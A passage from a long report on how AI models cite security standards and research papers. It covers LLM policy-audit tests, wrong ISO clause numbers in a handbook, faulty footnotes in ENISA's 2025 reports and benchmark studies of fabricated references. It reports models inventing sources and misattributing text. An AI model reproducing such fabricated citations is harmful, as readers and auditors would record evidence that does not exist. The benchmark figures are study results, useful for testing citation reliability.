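| Gemma 3n | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 78.3% | 75.0% |
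| Mistral 7B | 78.1% | 54.6% |

The recall scores are too close together to show how recall relates to judgement in general. But Phi-4 and the Gemma models show that a model can reproduce most of a standard's guidance and still judge a policy little better than chance.

In one error that resembles a bad citation, many models mistook the text of the ISO requirement for passages from the company's policy. Gemma 3n, for instance, reported that a policy mentioned data masking, which hides sensitive values, when only the requirement did. An auditor who trusted that answer would record evidence that did not exist. Negi and colleagues partly blame their own prompt, which contained both texts.

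The models' stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the examples the researchers examined, the scores depended on the verdict, at 90 or 95 for "conforms" and 30 for "does not conform". Gemma 3 4B gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Each set of policies in the study seems to have had only one auditor, so nobody knows how often two auditors would have disagreed. The study tested only what the documents said, not what the companies did. Because the prompts included the requirement, the scores do not measure the models' own knowledge of the standard, although Negi and colleagues present their method as a way to use that knowledge. The models are far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, which would probably do better.

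ReCon gave each model the control and asked for a verdict, so it measured how accurate the answers were. It did not ask the models to name the control that supports a claim.

German certification work poses a similar problem on a larger scale. The IT-Grundschutz method, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, divides security into modules, each with its own requirements. In *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification*, Muth and Margraf (2025) designed a system of eight cooperating models to help certifiers apply the method. They expect demand to grow because the EU's NIS2 directive raises the number of organisations in Germany with security duties from about 4,500 to 29,500.

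Two of the eight models answer questions, one about IT-Grundschutz and the other about the company. Five carry out steps of the certification, and the last coordinates the others and checks their work. All eight use a database that stores passages of text and the links between requirements.

Muth and Margraf propose measures for such a system. One of them, faithfulness, compares an answer with the reference documents, so it is a form of support check. Precision and recall would show whether the system selects the right requirements for a company, which comes closest to a test of control numbers. The evaluation is only planned, and it would need test questions that an expert has reviewed.

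Multiple-choice tests do not require citations. *CyberMaskQA* (Gaddi, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberMetric, a collection of up to 10,000 questions that GPT-3.5 generated from NIST standards, textbooks and other sources, as mainly a test of factual knowledge. CyberMaskQA's own questions are more realistic. For example, a model has to apply a company's access policy to a record of login attempts. People checked the scenarios that refer to a standard against the original text. But the model only has to choose one of four answers, so it can score full marks without identifying any clause of a standard.

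A test of citations would instead have the model give the source of a requirement, with each part of the answer graded separately. A model that answered "NIST SP 800-63B-4, section 5.1.1.2, should not" would get the issuer, number and revision right but the section and requirement level wrong. A company could then see which parts it still had to check by hand.

### Wrong clause numbers in a handbook

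*Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026) gives a small but detailed example of these errors. The book explains how to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and matches the agent's security features to 17 standards, laws and other frameworks. Soldani drafted, reviewed and revised it with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which helped turn his outlines and source material into prose. He takes responsibility for the result, but no independent reviewer checked it.

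On 24 August 2026, Soldani compared the book's references with the publishers' records. He found wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, in seven rows of his table and in one worked example. The table now has 14 rows, so if it had 14 then, half were wrong. He does not list these among the errors that reached print, which suggests that he caught them before publication.

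The correct numbers for such clauses can be close together. Clause 8.1 covers planning and controlling operations, 8.2 covers assessing the risks of AI, 8.3 covers dealing with those risks, and 8.4 covers assessing an AI system's impact. Clause 6.1.2 also covers risk assessment, so the subject alone does not determine the number. A company that followed the wrong clause could prepare evidence for a risk assessment when the auditor wanted an impact assessment.

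Soldani does not say whether he or one of the agents introduced the wrong numbers, so the case cannot show how often models make this mistake. But such errors can clearly remain in a carefully organised book until someone compares the numbers with the issuer's list. The book's automated checks, 233 in the latest edition, catch mechanical faults, such as broken cross-references or listed sources that the text never cites. Soldani admits that they cannot catch a claim that is "well-formed and wrong".

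The same review found an error that checking the article number would not have caught. The book correctly cited Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which lists five things that a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. But it gave only four, leaving out the ability to disregard or reverse the system's output.

It also missed an outdated citation. The book cited the 2016 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for checking that systems meet their requirements. Soldani confirmed that the DOI was correct but did not notice that a 2024 edition had already replaced the 2016 one. He found this in November, after the book's first edition had come out, and added an automated test that rejects the 2016 edition of the standard.

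Two national agencies published an international guideline on secure AI jointly with 17 partners, as the book already said. An automated summary attributed the guideline to a single agency and so raised a false alarm about a sound citation. Soldani caught the summary's mistake before it reached the book by checking the agencies' own announcements.

His November review covered the identity, edition and status of every standard, law and paper in the book, but not what each one requires. Readers can therefore be more confident that the documents exist and are current than that they support the table.

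### Standards that readers have to buy

Soldani could correct the ISO/IEC 42001 numbers without buying the standard because ISO's public catalogue lists the standard's clause headings. He could find about 25 control numbers from Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 only in other people's summaries, so although they may all be right, he marked them as unverified and told readers to check them against their own copies.

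The heading of clause 8.4 shows that it concerns impact assessment, but not what the assessment must contain, who has to carry it out, or whether the clause uses "shall" or "should". The support check therefore requires buying the standard, and a small company that wants to check one sentence from a chatbot may decide the price is too high.

An automated checker with web access faces the same barrier. It can open the catalogue page, but then has to rely on summaries by consultants and training companies, which may copy each other's mistakes. If a model was trained on those same summaries, its agreement with them is not independent evidence. A "supported" result should therefore indicate whether the checker compared the claim with the standard or with a summary.

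Negi and colleagues note that an earlier method for checking policies assumed that the company already had the ISO text, which often requires a paid subscription. They ask whether a model's own knowledge could replace the text. That knowledge might be enough for a first look at a policy, but it cannot verify a citation, because the model would be checking its memory of the standard against the same memory.

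A free standard can depend on paywalled ones. Anyone can download FIPS 140-3, but it refers to ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the module requirements and to ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests. FIPS 140-2 set out its requirements directly. A buyer can still look up a module's certificate for free, but now has to consult a paywalled ISO standard to find out exactly which requirements the module had to meet.

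A reader without a copy of the standard can ask whoever makes the claim to quote the clause exactly and name the edition. A colleague or auditor who has the standard can check the quotation in a few minutes. A free document such as NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, may support a general claim about good practice, but it cannot show that a company meets ISO/IEC 27001. A company that has promised a customer ISO certification therefore needs somebody who has read the ISO text.

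## The false footnotes in the EU cybersecurity agency's 2025 reports

In 2025, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports containing links that did not work. The first, its yearly survey of the cyberattacks that EU countries face, came out in October. The second, on attacks against public administration, came out on 6 November.

Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany became suspicious of the reports because many passages sounded inconclusive, so they tried the links, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. They concluded that an AI model had invented some of the sources. *Der Spiegel* published their findings, including a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 (5.3%) in one report. The total matches the yearly survey by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*,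 whose last footnote is number 492. The press accounts give no count for the November report, Bakatsis's *ENISA Sectorial Threat Landscape* (2025).

ENISA told Der Spiegel that it took responsibility for "deficiencies". It blamed "human errors" and said that AI had made only "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, neither report disclosed the use of AI.

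Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, objected most to a public authority publishing a report that readers could not trace to its sources. "All it would have taken was one click," he said. Linus Neumann, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the affair embarrassing for an agency that is supposed to be Europe's central source of independent expertise.

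Dietrich's remark is fair for a single dead link. One person could open all 492 links in about four hours, at half a minute each, and a program could do it much faster. Reading the sources would take about 41 hours, at five minutes each.

### From "incorrect" to "hallucinated"

The published accounts do not all describe the same error. heise online reports 26 "incorrect" footnotes. hatr, a journalist who interviewed one of the researchers, wrote that 5% of the links returned a "page not found" error, and a translated summary of the Spiegel article on Ground News gives the share of footnotes with dead links as "almost 5%". Since 5% of the 492 footnotes is 24.6, "almost 5%" would mean at most 24 dead links. The percentage may be loosely rounded, or the 26 may include links that opened the wrong page. None of these accounts lists the footnotes.

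They also disagree about what ENISA admitted. heise online's subheading says officials admitted to "numerous hallucinated sources", but the words it quotes from ENISA admit less than that. iAfrica repeated the subheading's claim in May 2026. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, a commentary from Stanford University, refers more carefully to "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous references", although its opening paragraph says the reports were based partly on research that did not exist.

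### Telling an invented link from a dead one

A link can stop working because a company has reorganised its website or deleted an old post, but that is a weaker explanation for a new report about recent events. The Threat Landscape covers July 2024 to June 2025, and many of the addresses in its footnotes contain a date from those two years, so the pages had little time to disappear before October 2025. The rate of 5.3% doesn't establish the cause either, although it is within the range that Rao and colleagues found for links from chatbots with search.

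As with the chatbots' links, the Wayback Machine is the best place to start. If it has a copy of the page from before the report came out, the link has almost certainly decayed. If it has no copy, the reader can check whether it saved other pages that the website published that month. If it did, the missing copy is stronger evidence that the page never existed than if the archive rarely saved pages from the site.

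The publisher's naming habits can provide stronger evidence, as they did here. Security companies have their own names for the groups they track, and Microsoft is strict about its names and has published a guide to them. It uses "Midnight Blizzard" for a group of hackers linked to Russia that is widely known as APT29. According to hatr, the Threat Landscape cited a supposed Microsoft blog post whose address contained "APT29".

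ENISA's other footnotes show how consistent the companies are. Microsoft's addresses use "blizzard" for Russian groups, as in "seashell-blizzard" and "void-blizzard", and "sleet" for a North Korean one. Addresses from four of the companies that the two reports cite on APT29 contain a name for the group:

| Company | Name in the address |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | midnight-blizzard |
| Trend Micro | earth-koshchei |
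| Amazon | apt29 |
| Check Point | apt29 |

The letters "apt29" are therefore suspicious in a Microsoft web address but normal in one from Amazon or Check Point. A reader also has to allow for name changes, because Microsoft called the same group Nobelium until 2023.

Judging a web address by its appearance can cause false alarms. Bakatsis cites a page of EU statistics whose address includes "stood_at_49.0.25_of_GDP". The number looks garbled because the website writes a percent sign as ".25". The figure is 49.0%, as in his text.

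If a search for the cited title finds it at a new address, the old link broke because the page moved. If the search finds only a similar page with a different title, the reference is probably garbled, and if it finds nothing, the reference may be fabricated. Most of ENISA's footnotes are hard to check this way because they give an address but no title, author or date. When the address is wrong, the reader can search only for the words in it.

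Full references would also have given the researchers more evidence about who or what wrote them, because they include titles and authors, which bare links lack. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, looked for patterns across many references in a report by the consultancy KPMG. It argued that a person would not keep paraphrasing titles or mistaking topics for authors, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*.

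### Could light editing have produced the links?

ENISA's explanation is plausible for some kinds of error. A model that polishes a page of text writes the whole page out again, including the links unless the software protects them, and it can alter a name on the way, as in Szeider's experiment. ENISA's reports use the name APT29 for the group, so a model that rewrote a paragraph together with its footnotes could have replaced "midnight-blizzard" with "apt29" in a genuine address, which would break the link. The footnote would then be a garbled reference to a real Microsoft post, and the claim attached to it could still be correct.

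ENISA staff had a correct Microsoft address for an APT29 campaign, which is in footnote 71 of the November report as first published, right after the Amazon address that contains "apt29". This makes a garbled copy more likely, but it does not explain the other footnotes.

Light editing cannot explain an address that resembles no real page. For an address like that, somebody probably asked a model to suggest sources or to draft a passage with references. Anyone with the list of 26 could test ENISA's account by finding the closest real page for each address. Editing is a reasonable explanation if most of the addresses differ from real ones by a word or two, but not if most have no counterpart. ENISA could check this more directly by comparing the drafts from before and after the AI edit.

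Human error without AI is a less likely explanation in the APT29 case, because people usually copy a long address instead of typing it. Using a word processor to replace "Midnight Blizzard" with "APT29" throughout the text would not normally have changed the link, where the name is hyphenated. This argument rests on one published example, and none of the accounts prints the full address.

Careless copying could explain three other faulty links in the November report, although a language model could also have shortened them. Two addresses appear to be cut short, one after "noticia/2024/" and the other after "societe/cyberattaque". The report also gives two versions of the address for one Estonian news article, and one version is missing the last word.

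ENISA's claim of human error does not rule out an error by a model, since a person still had to approve the footnotes. The agency could have removed the links before the AI edit and restored them afterwards, or run a program to list every address that had changed.

### What ENISA changed

ENISA has revised both reports. The log at the end of the Threat Landscape has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both read "References edited". On 9 January 2026, ENISA posted a notice that version 1.2 of the November report corrected "some broken links and typos". ENISA does not mention AI or identify the changed footnotes in either the log or the notice.

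The corrected Threat Landscape, also version 1.2, still has 492 footnotes, so ENISA probably replaced bad links instead of deleting them. Its links to Microsoft pages about APT29 now contain "midnight-blizzard".

The main results appear to be the same. An ENISA booklet from October 2025 and version 1.2 both attribute about 60% of intrusions to phishing and 21.3% to exploited software vulnerabilities, and both report that 53.7% of incidents affected essential organisations. A passage about AI that Paganini (2025) quoted on 6 October in *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* also matches version 1.2 word for word. These comparisons cover only a small part of the report, so ENISA may have reworded other claims.

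Replacing a dead link without rechecking the claim can make a report harder to check. If the writers had read a real page and a model later garbled its address, restoring the address repairs the citation. But if a model supplied both the claim and the source, nobody may have had any evidence for the claim. An editor who then adds the address of a real page on a similar subject turns a fabricated reference into an unsupported citation, which is harder for readers to notice than a dead link.

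To repair a false footnote, an editor should therefore start with the source the authors originally read. The editor opens that source, or a proposed replacement, finds the relevant passage and compares its names, dates and figures with those in the claim. If they don't match, the editor has to change or remove the claim. The log should record the old and new footnotes and whether the sentence changed.

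In version 1.2, Boutemeur and colleagues cite the same Microsoft post twice in one paragraph, as notes 242 and 245. Its address refers to an APT29 phishing campaign and contains the date 29 October 2024. Note 245 looks right because it is attached to a claim about that campaign, but note 242 is attached to a claim that the group broke into Microsoft's systems in January 2024. The post may mention the earlier attack, but a working link with the right group name doesn't establish that it does.

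Elsewhere in version 1.2, the addresses suggest plainer mismatches:

| Note | Claim in the report | Subject of the cited page, judging by its address |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Police disabled seven families of malware in Operation Endgame in May 2025 | An arrest in Moldova over the DoppelPaymer ransomware |
| 235 | Authorities shut down a service that helped malware evade antivirus programs | Microsoft's action against Lumma, a program that steals passwords |
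| 321 | The group APT28 broke into a network through a neighbour's Wi-Fi | A German security advisory, cited in note 279 for North Koreans who pose as IT workers |

The report does cite a Europol page on Operation Endgame, in note 223, but for a claim about criminal web forums. Moving sentences around can easily cause such errors, so they are not evidence of AI. It is also unclear whether the errors date from October or from the later edits.

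Version 1.2 also contains at least one broken link. Notes 386 and 387 each contain half of one archive address, so neither leads to the archived page.

### Was any finding false?

None of the press accounts identifies a finding that was false because of a bad footnote. The percentages in the Threat Landscape come from 4,875 incidents that ENISA compiled mostly from public sources, with some anonymised information from governments and companies. Twenty-six wrong links in the text would not change those percentages unless some of the incidents were also invented, and nobody has reported any that were.

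The footnotes matter more when ENISA links an attack to a country. Boutemeur and colleagues say they base these links entirely on the conclusions of national authorities and trusted security companies, which they cite. If the citation for such a claim is false, the report gives no other evidence that, for example, Russia was behind the attack. The supposed Microsoft post about APT29 was a source of this kind.

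The November report contains errors that a test for dead links would have missed. Bakatsis gives the share of incidents caused by groups linked to states as 2.5% in two places and 1.2% in another. Out of 586 incidents, those shares are about 15 and 7. At least one figure must be wrong, unless he counted different things in each case.

He also describes a surge of data breaches in the last three months of 2024. One of his examples is stolen credentials from Dutch municipalities, but the article he cites is, judging by its Dutch web address, about the municipality of Almere leaking residents' data through a wrong print setting. Another example is files from Romanian institutions, for which he cites a post on X. The number in a post's address encodes the time of posting, and this post dates from 25 January 2024, about eight months before the surge began.

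The Threat Landscape has a similar problem with a figure about AI. In the body, Boutemeur and colleagues cite KnowBe4, a company that sells anti-phishing training, for the claim that over 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. The summary changes this to more than 80% of all "social engineering activity worldwide", a category that also includes fraudulent phone calls. The summary has no footnote for the figure, so checking every link would not have revealed the mistake.

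## How often models invent research references: the GhostCite study and later audits

A published report such as ENISA's contains only the references that survived editing, so it can't show how often models invent them. Researchers measure this by asking models for references and looking each one up. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models. They also searched published AI and security papers for untraceable references, which they call ghost citations, and asked researchers how they check their sources.

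### Thirteen models, forty fields

Xu and colleagues divided computer science into 40 fields, including cryptography and security. For each field, they gave the models an example paper and requested 10, 20 or 30 related references, each with a title, authors, venue and year. The prompt required exactly that number and did not allow an empty list. A model that was asked for 10 references but could recall only six suitable papers had to break the rules or invent the other four.

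The paper's total of 375,440 references is the number the researchers requested. They could extract and check only 331,809, because some models often broke the required format. Of these, 166,876 (50.3%) were invalid, meaning a search found no work with a closely matching title. The table gives each model's invalid share overall, then with a setting for web search and step-by-step reasoning turned off and on.

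| Model | Overall | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.23% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.25% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.84% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.52% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 41.86% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.84% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.92% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.47% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | 71.90% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
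| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 78.64% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.98% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 87.47% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.93% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The search setting in the last two columns probably didn't make nine of the 13 models search at all, since it changed their rates by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and they acknowledge that its settings may not switch on each company's own search tools. The columns are therefore weak evidence that search does not help.

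In cryptography and security, 59.96% of the references were invalid, give or take 4.2 points. That was the twelfth-highest rate among the 40 fields, which ranged from 28.80% for computational linguistics to 80.19% for digital libraries. Networking, which overlaps with security, had a rate of 73.42%.

The example papers in the prompts may account for part of these differences. In cryptography, the real paper that models cited most often was the 1978 paper that introduced RSA encryption, which textbooks routinely cover. In networking, it was a narrow paper on routing traffic through satellites, which may well have been the example in the prompt. Grok 4 Fast got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong because it mostly assembled titles from parts of the example. A different example might have given a different rate for the same field.

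The share of invalid references also rose with the supposed publication year, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025, a year the models' training text barely covered.

### What a title match accepts

Xu and colleagues' program, CiteVerifier, searches for each cited title in DBLP and Google Scholar, and then on the web. It compares the title with each result by counting the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It converts this count, relative to the title's length, into a similarity between 0 and 1. The program accepts the reference if the best match scores above 0.9.

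Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored at or below the 0.9 threshold, compared with 50.3% of those that models wrote. The researchers also checked 800 of the models' references by hand. All 400 that the program had accepted were valid, and 392 of the 400 it had rejected were invalid.

But a small edit to a long title can greatly change its meaning. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* has 55 characters, so the threshold allows about five changes. If a model cited "Version 1.4", which does not exist, the program would accept the title because it would differ by one character and score about 0.98.

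The program also does not check the authors, year, venue or DOI, or whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for. A reference that credits RFC 8446 to "Dierks and Rescorla, 2008" would pass if the title were right. A reference to a real paper fails if the model shortens or paraphrases the title too much. The study's "invalid" references can therefore include garbled references to real papers as well as fabricated ones, and a "valid" reference may still have invented authors.

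### Ghost citations in published papers

For their second experiment, Xu and colleagues collected 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS). Just under a tenth of the papers (5,446) came from the security conferences.

CiteVerifier extracted about 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for those by hand.

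| Result of the manual search | References |
|---|---|
| A real work | 1,301 |
| A website, code repository or other non-academic source | 490 |
| A real work with wrong details | 136 |
| Nothing traceable | 603 |

The last two rows add up to 739 invalid references, or about one in 3,000, spread over 604 papers. Only 29.2% of the references the program flagged were invalid, so a conference that rejected papers based only on the program's flags would have punished many careful authors.

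The share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, averaging 0.89%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%, or about 235 of the year's 14,607 papers, compared with 130 at the earlier average. Xu and colleagues suspect the increase came from AI agents that draft whole sections with their references, but their main evidence is the timing.

Authors also cited untraceable papers before ChatGPT existed. A 2022 USENIX Security paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference, but the full proceedings contain no such paper. Other errors spread by copying. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for the AugMix method, probably because the "cite" button on the website OpenReview supplied it. Some cases do look like a model's work, such as a 2025 reference to "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in a "Journal of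 Software Engineering".

The security conferences had about the same rate as the AI conferences over the six years, 1.01% against 1.08%. NDSS had the highest rate of all eight, at 2.56%, and IEEE S&P the lowest, at 0.56%, but these rates are based on only 18 and six papers, respectively. The number of invalid references rose more sharply at the AI conferences, so the jump to 1.61% may overstate the increase at the security conferences.

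The true number of invalid references could be much higher than 739. To see what the program had missed, the researchers checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no invalid ones. However, if 0.75% of the accepted references were invalid, a sample of 400 would contain none about one time in 20. In a collection of 2.2 million, 0.75% is more than 16,000 references.

Xu and colleagues also gave each of the 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from this collection and asked which were real. The average accuracy was 38%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%. Random guessing would average 50%, so ignorance alone does not explain these results. The sample may have contained unusually misleading cases, such as real papers that are hard to find and wrong titles that many authors have copied. Accuracy on ordinary references may therefore be better than 38%, but asking a chatbot is still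 a poor way to check whether a reference exists.

### How authors and reviewers check

For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues advertised a survey on social media and sent it to 300 authors and committee members from the same conferences. They received 97 responses and discarded three as inconsistent.

Most of the remaining 94 described themselves as careful. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 87% said they would look up an AI-suggested reference even if it seemed perfect. Yet 39 of the 94 (41.5%) had pasted a ready-made bibliography entry without checking it, although only 13 of them did so often. Thirteen of the AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. Of the 84 who answered a question about whether they check that a cited paper contains the claim, 48 said they do so every time.

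Reviewers catch few of the reference errors that authors miss. Of the 30 respondents who answered the reviewer questions, seven read the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five do not look at it. Only six had ever suspected that a submission contained fake references. Of all respondents, 74.5% thought peer review did little or nothing to catch errors in references, and 70.2% firmly wanted conferences to check submissions automatically.

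A small group of volunteers, a third of them master's students or undergraduates, reported these habits, and people tend to overstate their diligence. The paper also says that participants who used AI inserted invalid citations at higher rates, but a survey about habits and opinions could not have measured that.

### Recent and little-known papers

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, tested whether models invent more references when the user wants recent work. He asked ten models, mostly small or mid-sized ones without search, for papers on 101 topics in four fields. Some prompts asked for "the most important and influential" papers, and others asked for the main advances from 2020 to 2025.

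He classed 74.1% of the references as hallucinated when he asked for recent work and 55.0% when he asked for influential work. Every model did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate also varied by field. It was 26.6% for language processing and AI, which fill much of the open web, and 50.1% for structural engineering, whose journals mostly require a subscription.

The rates by field and by model are lower than the rates by period, probably because they include an easier task, in which the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied. The rates by model range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

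Limiting references to a strict range of years has an even larger effect. Zhao and colleagues took 144 questions from six subject areas and had four older models write a paragraph with references for each. With no limit on dates, their program could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. When the prompt restricted the years, usually to about the last five, those shares fell to 11.9% and 1.9%. The shares for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, fell from below 10% to just over 1%.

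Search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. All three models could use their makers' own search tools.

| Papers | Details correct | References with every detail correct |
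|---|---|---|
| Famous | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| From 2025 and 2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The models invented 1.8% of the details and left out 10.1%, usually issue numbers or DOIs. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because a list of authors counted as correct if the first surname was right. When Rao and Callison-Burch let the models revise their references against records from a bibliographic service, the share of references with every detail correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

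Real references are also more likely than invented ones to recur when somebody repeats the question. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Of the titles that at least three models gave, 95.6% were real. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a software package exists, because different models often invent the same package names.

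### Demands for references

Naser also ran a control in which the prompt told the models, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference, and he concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. But the control shows only that models can obey an instruction not to cite, because it didn't test prompts that leave references unmentioned. Google's Bard, for example, sometimes added links without being asked.

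Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, provide a better comparison, though a small one. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation requirements, then looked up the references in three indexes. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without requirements more often contained unsupported claims. A user who stops asking for references may therefore get fewer of the invalid references that a lookup can find, but more unsupported claims, which it can't detect.

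Asking for more references does not always make them less reliable. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between lists of 10, 20 and 30 references. Zhao and colleagues compared requests for a paragraph with five references and a short literature survey with eight. The share of references they could confirm was higher in the survey for Claude Sonnet (47.5%, up from 38.1%) but lower for Qwen (2.0%, down from 9.0%). Claude had probably learned enough real papers to fill the longer list.

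### Models that decline

The broadest test of newer models comes from medicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked models to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search.

Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The smallest model from each company was the worst at naming real papers.

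Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and the other models each declined less than 3% of the time. Declining was often the right response, because 50 of the 69 passages had included a fabricated reference when published, and some may have no real paper that fits. The models seldom repeated the published fabrications and made up new ones instead.

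Topaz and colleagues also compared the other details and found errors that a title match would miss. They called a reference verifiable if its title was real and its DOI or PubMed number led to the same paper. Only 51.7% of verifiable references had a correct author list. Models typically gave the right first author and invented the rest.

| Model | Verifiable references | Correct authors, among verifiable references | Every detail correct, among all responses |
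|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

A test that looked only at titles would rank these three models about equally.

Newer models do not always invent references less often than their predecessors. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

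### Why the rates range from 3% to 98%

The studies set different tasks and count different things.

| Study | Search | Task | What counts as bad | Rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Doubtful | List an exact number of papers | No title more than 0.9 similar | 14–95% |
| Naser | No | List at least eight papers, or choose five from a list | Under 80 points out of 100 for title, authors and year | 11–57% |
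| Zhao and colleagues | No | Write a paragraph with five references | Under 0.60 out of 1 for title, authors, year and venue | 16–44%, plus 46–56% unresolved |
| Topaz and colleagues | No | Supply one missing reference | No matching title in four indexes | 10–98% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Yes | Complete the reference for a named paper | Any detail wrong or missing | 46–54% |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Answer a research question with links | Link neither live nor archived | 3–13% |

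Changing only the definition of a hallucinated reference can cut the measured rate by more than half. Naser gave each reference up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted it as real if it scored at least 80. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, so he would class it as hallucinated, whereas Xu and colleagues would accept it. When he lowered the threshold to 65, the overall rate fell from 41.7% to 17.4%. The lower figure is probably closer to the true fabrication rate, because he sampled 75 references that scored between the two thresholds and found that 71 were real.

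Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's rate of invented references was 14.2% in the study by Xu and colleagues, and 28.9% or 14.0% in Naser's, depending on the standard used. Llama's rate was instead lower in Naser's study, at 33.5% or 11.8%, compared with 45.8% in the study by Xu and colleagues, so the topics and prompts must matter as well.

Zhao and colleagues left a middle group of references unresolved instead of using a single cut-off. They checked 35 references from that group by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, but could not settle the other 15. Counting the whole group as fabricated, or as real, would have misclassified many references.

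The fabrication rate also depends on the task. A model that only has to complete the reference for a paper the user named has less to invent than one asked for 30 papers on a topic, which must supply every title. The tests with working search had easier tasks or counted only links, so the effect of search is hard to isolate, but models with search fabricated far less in every one of those tests.

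Even with search, the share of links that did not work varied by field. Across 32 fields, Rao and colleagues found that it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

### Which results apply to security questions

Xu and colleagues give the only direct figures on invented references in security. The rate was 59.96% for references that models wrote about cryptography and security, and 1.01% for papers at security conferences. The model figure is an average over 13 models from 2024 and 2025, several of them small, so it doesn't predict the rate for a current chatbot. Models did invent references more often in security than in the typical field in that test. The conference papers had already been through their authors' own checks and peer review, which remove some of the errors.

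The 24 computer science questions that Zhao and colleagues used also included some on security. They could confirm 13.2% of the references for the computer science questions, close to the 12.0% for all subjects, but 24 questions are too few to give a separate rate for security.

The effect of recency probably carries over to security, because it appeared in computer science, medicine and engineering, both with and without search. It may matter more in security, where people often ask about attacks from the past few months. The gap between small and large models also appears across fields.

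The medical percentages are only a rough guide to how often models invent security references. Medicine has PubMed, a large free index that gives each paper a number, while security research is scattered across conference proceedings, preprints and company reports. Models may also have learned one literature better than the other. The invented co-authors are a better guide because that error isn't specific to medicine.

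None of these rates covers RFCs, CVE numbers or clauses of ISO standards. A security team that wants a figure for its own work can collect 100 references from its model's answers to typical questions and look them up. If 20 are fabricated, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. The range is somewhat wider if many references come from the same few answers.

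## Checking that a reference exists: screening at security conferences

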